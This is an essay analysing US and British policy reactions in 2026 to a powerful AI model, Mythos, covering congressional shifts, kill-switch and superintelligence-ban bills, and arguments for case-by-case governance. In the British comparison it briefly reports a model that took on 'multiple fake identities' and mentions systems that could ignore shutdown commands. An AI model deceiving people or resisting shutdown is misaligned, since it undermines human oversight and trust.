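Several prominent people changed what they said after the events of 2026. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side". He had previously accused a "doomer industrial complex" of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Cruz joked about Skynet in 2016 and held a hearing in 2025 on winning the AI race, but in September 2026 he was helping to write a bill on catastrophic risk. In 2024 Lieu wanted to know "what is the threat" before cracking down on advanced models, but two years later he sponsored a bill to shut them down in an emergency.

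These changes were smaller than they look. Sacks conceded one kind of risk but still dismissed most of the others. Cruz continued to describe AI as a race with China. Lieu had signed a statement on extinction in 2023, so the events of 2026 may have revived a concern he already had. Trump mostly repeated his earlier views. Some Democrats were also unmoved, including a committee leader who told Solender that Coxon was wrong.

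Amram's November count suggests that concern had spread across Congress since January, though it doesn't show by how much. Public statements in an election year are also poor evidence of belief. After September, a Democrat could criticise Republican inaction on AI without having a firm opinion about superintelligence. A better test would be whether members still worked on the subject in 2027, when other news had replaced it.

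### One danger or a trajectory?

An official who learned only about Mythos would want to keep it away from criminals and fix the flaws it could find. An official who learned about the broader trend in AI capabilities would also ask what models might do in two years and prepare for abilities nobody had yet demonstrated.

The White House mostly did the first. Bessent worried about banks and infrastructure, and even Sacks's concession was about cyberattacks. The national security practitioners surveyed during these months also ranked deliberate misuse by adversaries as the greatest threat. The June order is a partial exception because it set up a process for reviewing models that companies had not yet released, but the government would still decide whether each model was dangerous only after it existed.

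Congress went further in its discussions. The Cruz bill covered biological and nuclear threats, the kill-switch bills were based on the assumption that a company might have to stop its own model, and Hawley's hearing was largely about AI that automates AI research. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the ban on superintelligence as a response to recent events. The ban would cover systems able to overthrow a government or ignore a shutdown command. At least some members had therefore drawn conclusions about future systems from present ones, but those members could not get a bill passed.

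### Will reacting case by case work next time?

Leicht and Phillips-Robins argued in July that the government could not keep improvising. Mythos was in some ways an easy case, because companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks could use it to find and repair flaws before attackers had access to it. A few weeks' warning might have been enough then, but they describe three later problems that would require more.

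The first is biology. Software companies can release a fix quickly, but a government needs far longer to develop a vaccine, stockpile protective equipment or set up monitoring for new diseases. If the government starts only once a model can help design a pathogen, it will have to choose between banning the model for a long time and leaving people unprotected.

Another is open models, which anyone can download. Attackers can remove the models' safeguards, and a government can't take back the copies. The last is computing power. If AI becomes essential to the armed forces and chips are scarce, officials may regret exports they allowed months or years earlier.

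Leicht and Phillips-Robins also expect improvised decisions to be worse. Officials with no standard tests may ban a model because a rival company has complained, or hand the problem to intelligence agencies that work in secret. A company that saw what happened to Anthropic might keep quiet about a dangerous ability in its next model. They call this "governance by streetlight", because officials would deal only with the dangers that companies let them see. They mainly recommend a larger CAISI, tests designed for open models, and early work on defences against disease.

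The opposing case is that waiting for evidence worked with Mythos. The administration changed its mind when it saw a real danger, and major companies agreed to early testing without a new law. When officials went too far in June, they could reverse course in less than three weeks, whereas Congress might have taken years to repeal a bad law. A strict licensing law passed in 2023 could have slowed useful products for three years to guard against abilities that models didn't yet have. Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, called for companies to prove models safe before release, as drug makers must. That requirement would impose costs even if a particular danger never appeared.

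This is a reasonable argument for flexible rules but a weak one for waiting. Officials had time to react to Mythos because Anthropic chose to tell them about it and limit its release. OpenAI's officials knew about the German website weeks before the public did. Waiting for evidence works only if somebody has to provide it, so reporting rules like those in Warner's bill would be useful even to a government that didn't want to regulate anything else yet. Waiting is also much riskier for biological threats because the preparations take so long.

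Leicht and Phillips-Robins have their own leanings. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary under President Biden, when the Commerce Department was responsible for the earlier testing policy. They still agree with sceptics that restraint is often right, and warn that an arbitrary licensing system could hurt American companies without making anyone safer.

### The comparison with Britain

Britain had a government testing institute more than two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. Platformer reported that American officials looked at the institute's approach when they considered a review of their own. The institute could also discover worrying behaviour itself, and in 2026 it described an Anthropic model that had taken on "multiple fake identities", according to Irwin. In Washington, the events that influenced officials most came from companies or their staff, including Anthropic's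 announcement, Jassy's phone call and Coxon's post.

British policy changed direction less often. Ministers rejected a moratorium on superintelligence in January, and a ban and an emergency kill switch in September. In October they proposed powers to investigate AI security incidents. The institute may have helped keep policy steady by giving ministers regular information, but they also faced fewer sudden decisions because Britain has fewer leading AI companies to restrict.

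Britain's new powers were also about security. British officials had the Government Office for Science's scenarios for 2030, but they still chose to legislate on cyberattacks first.
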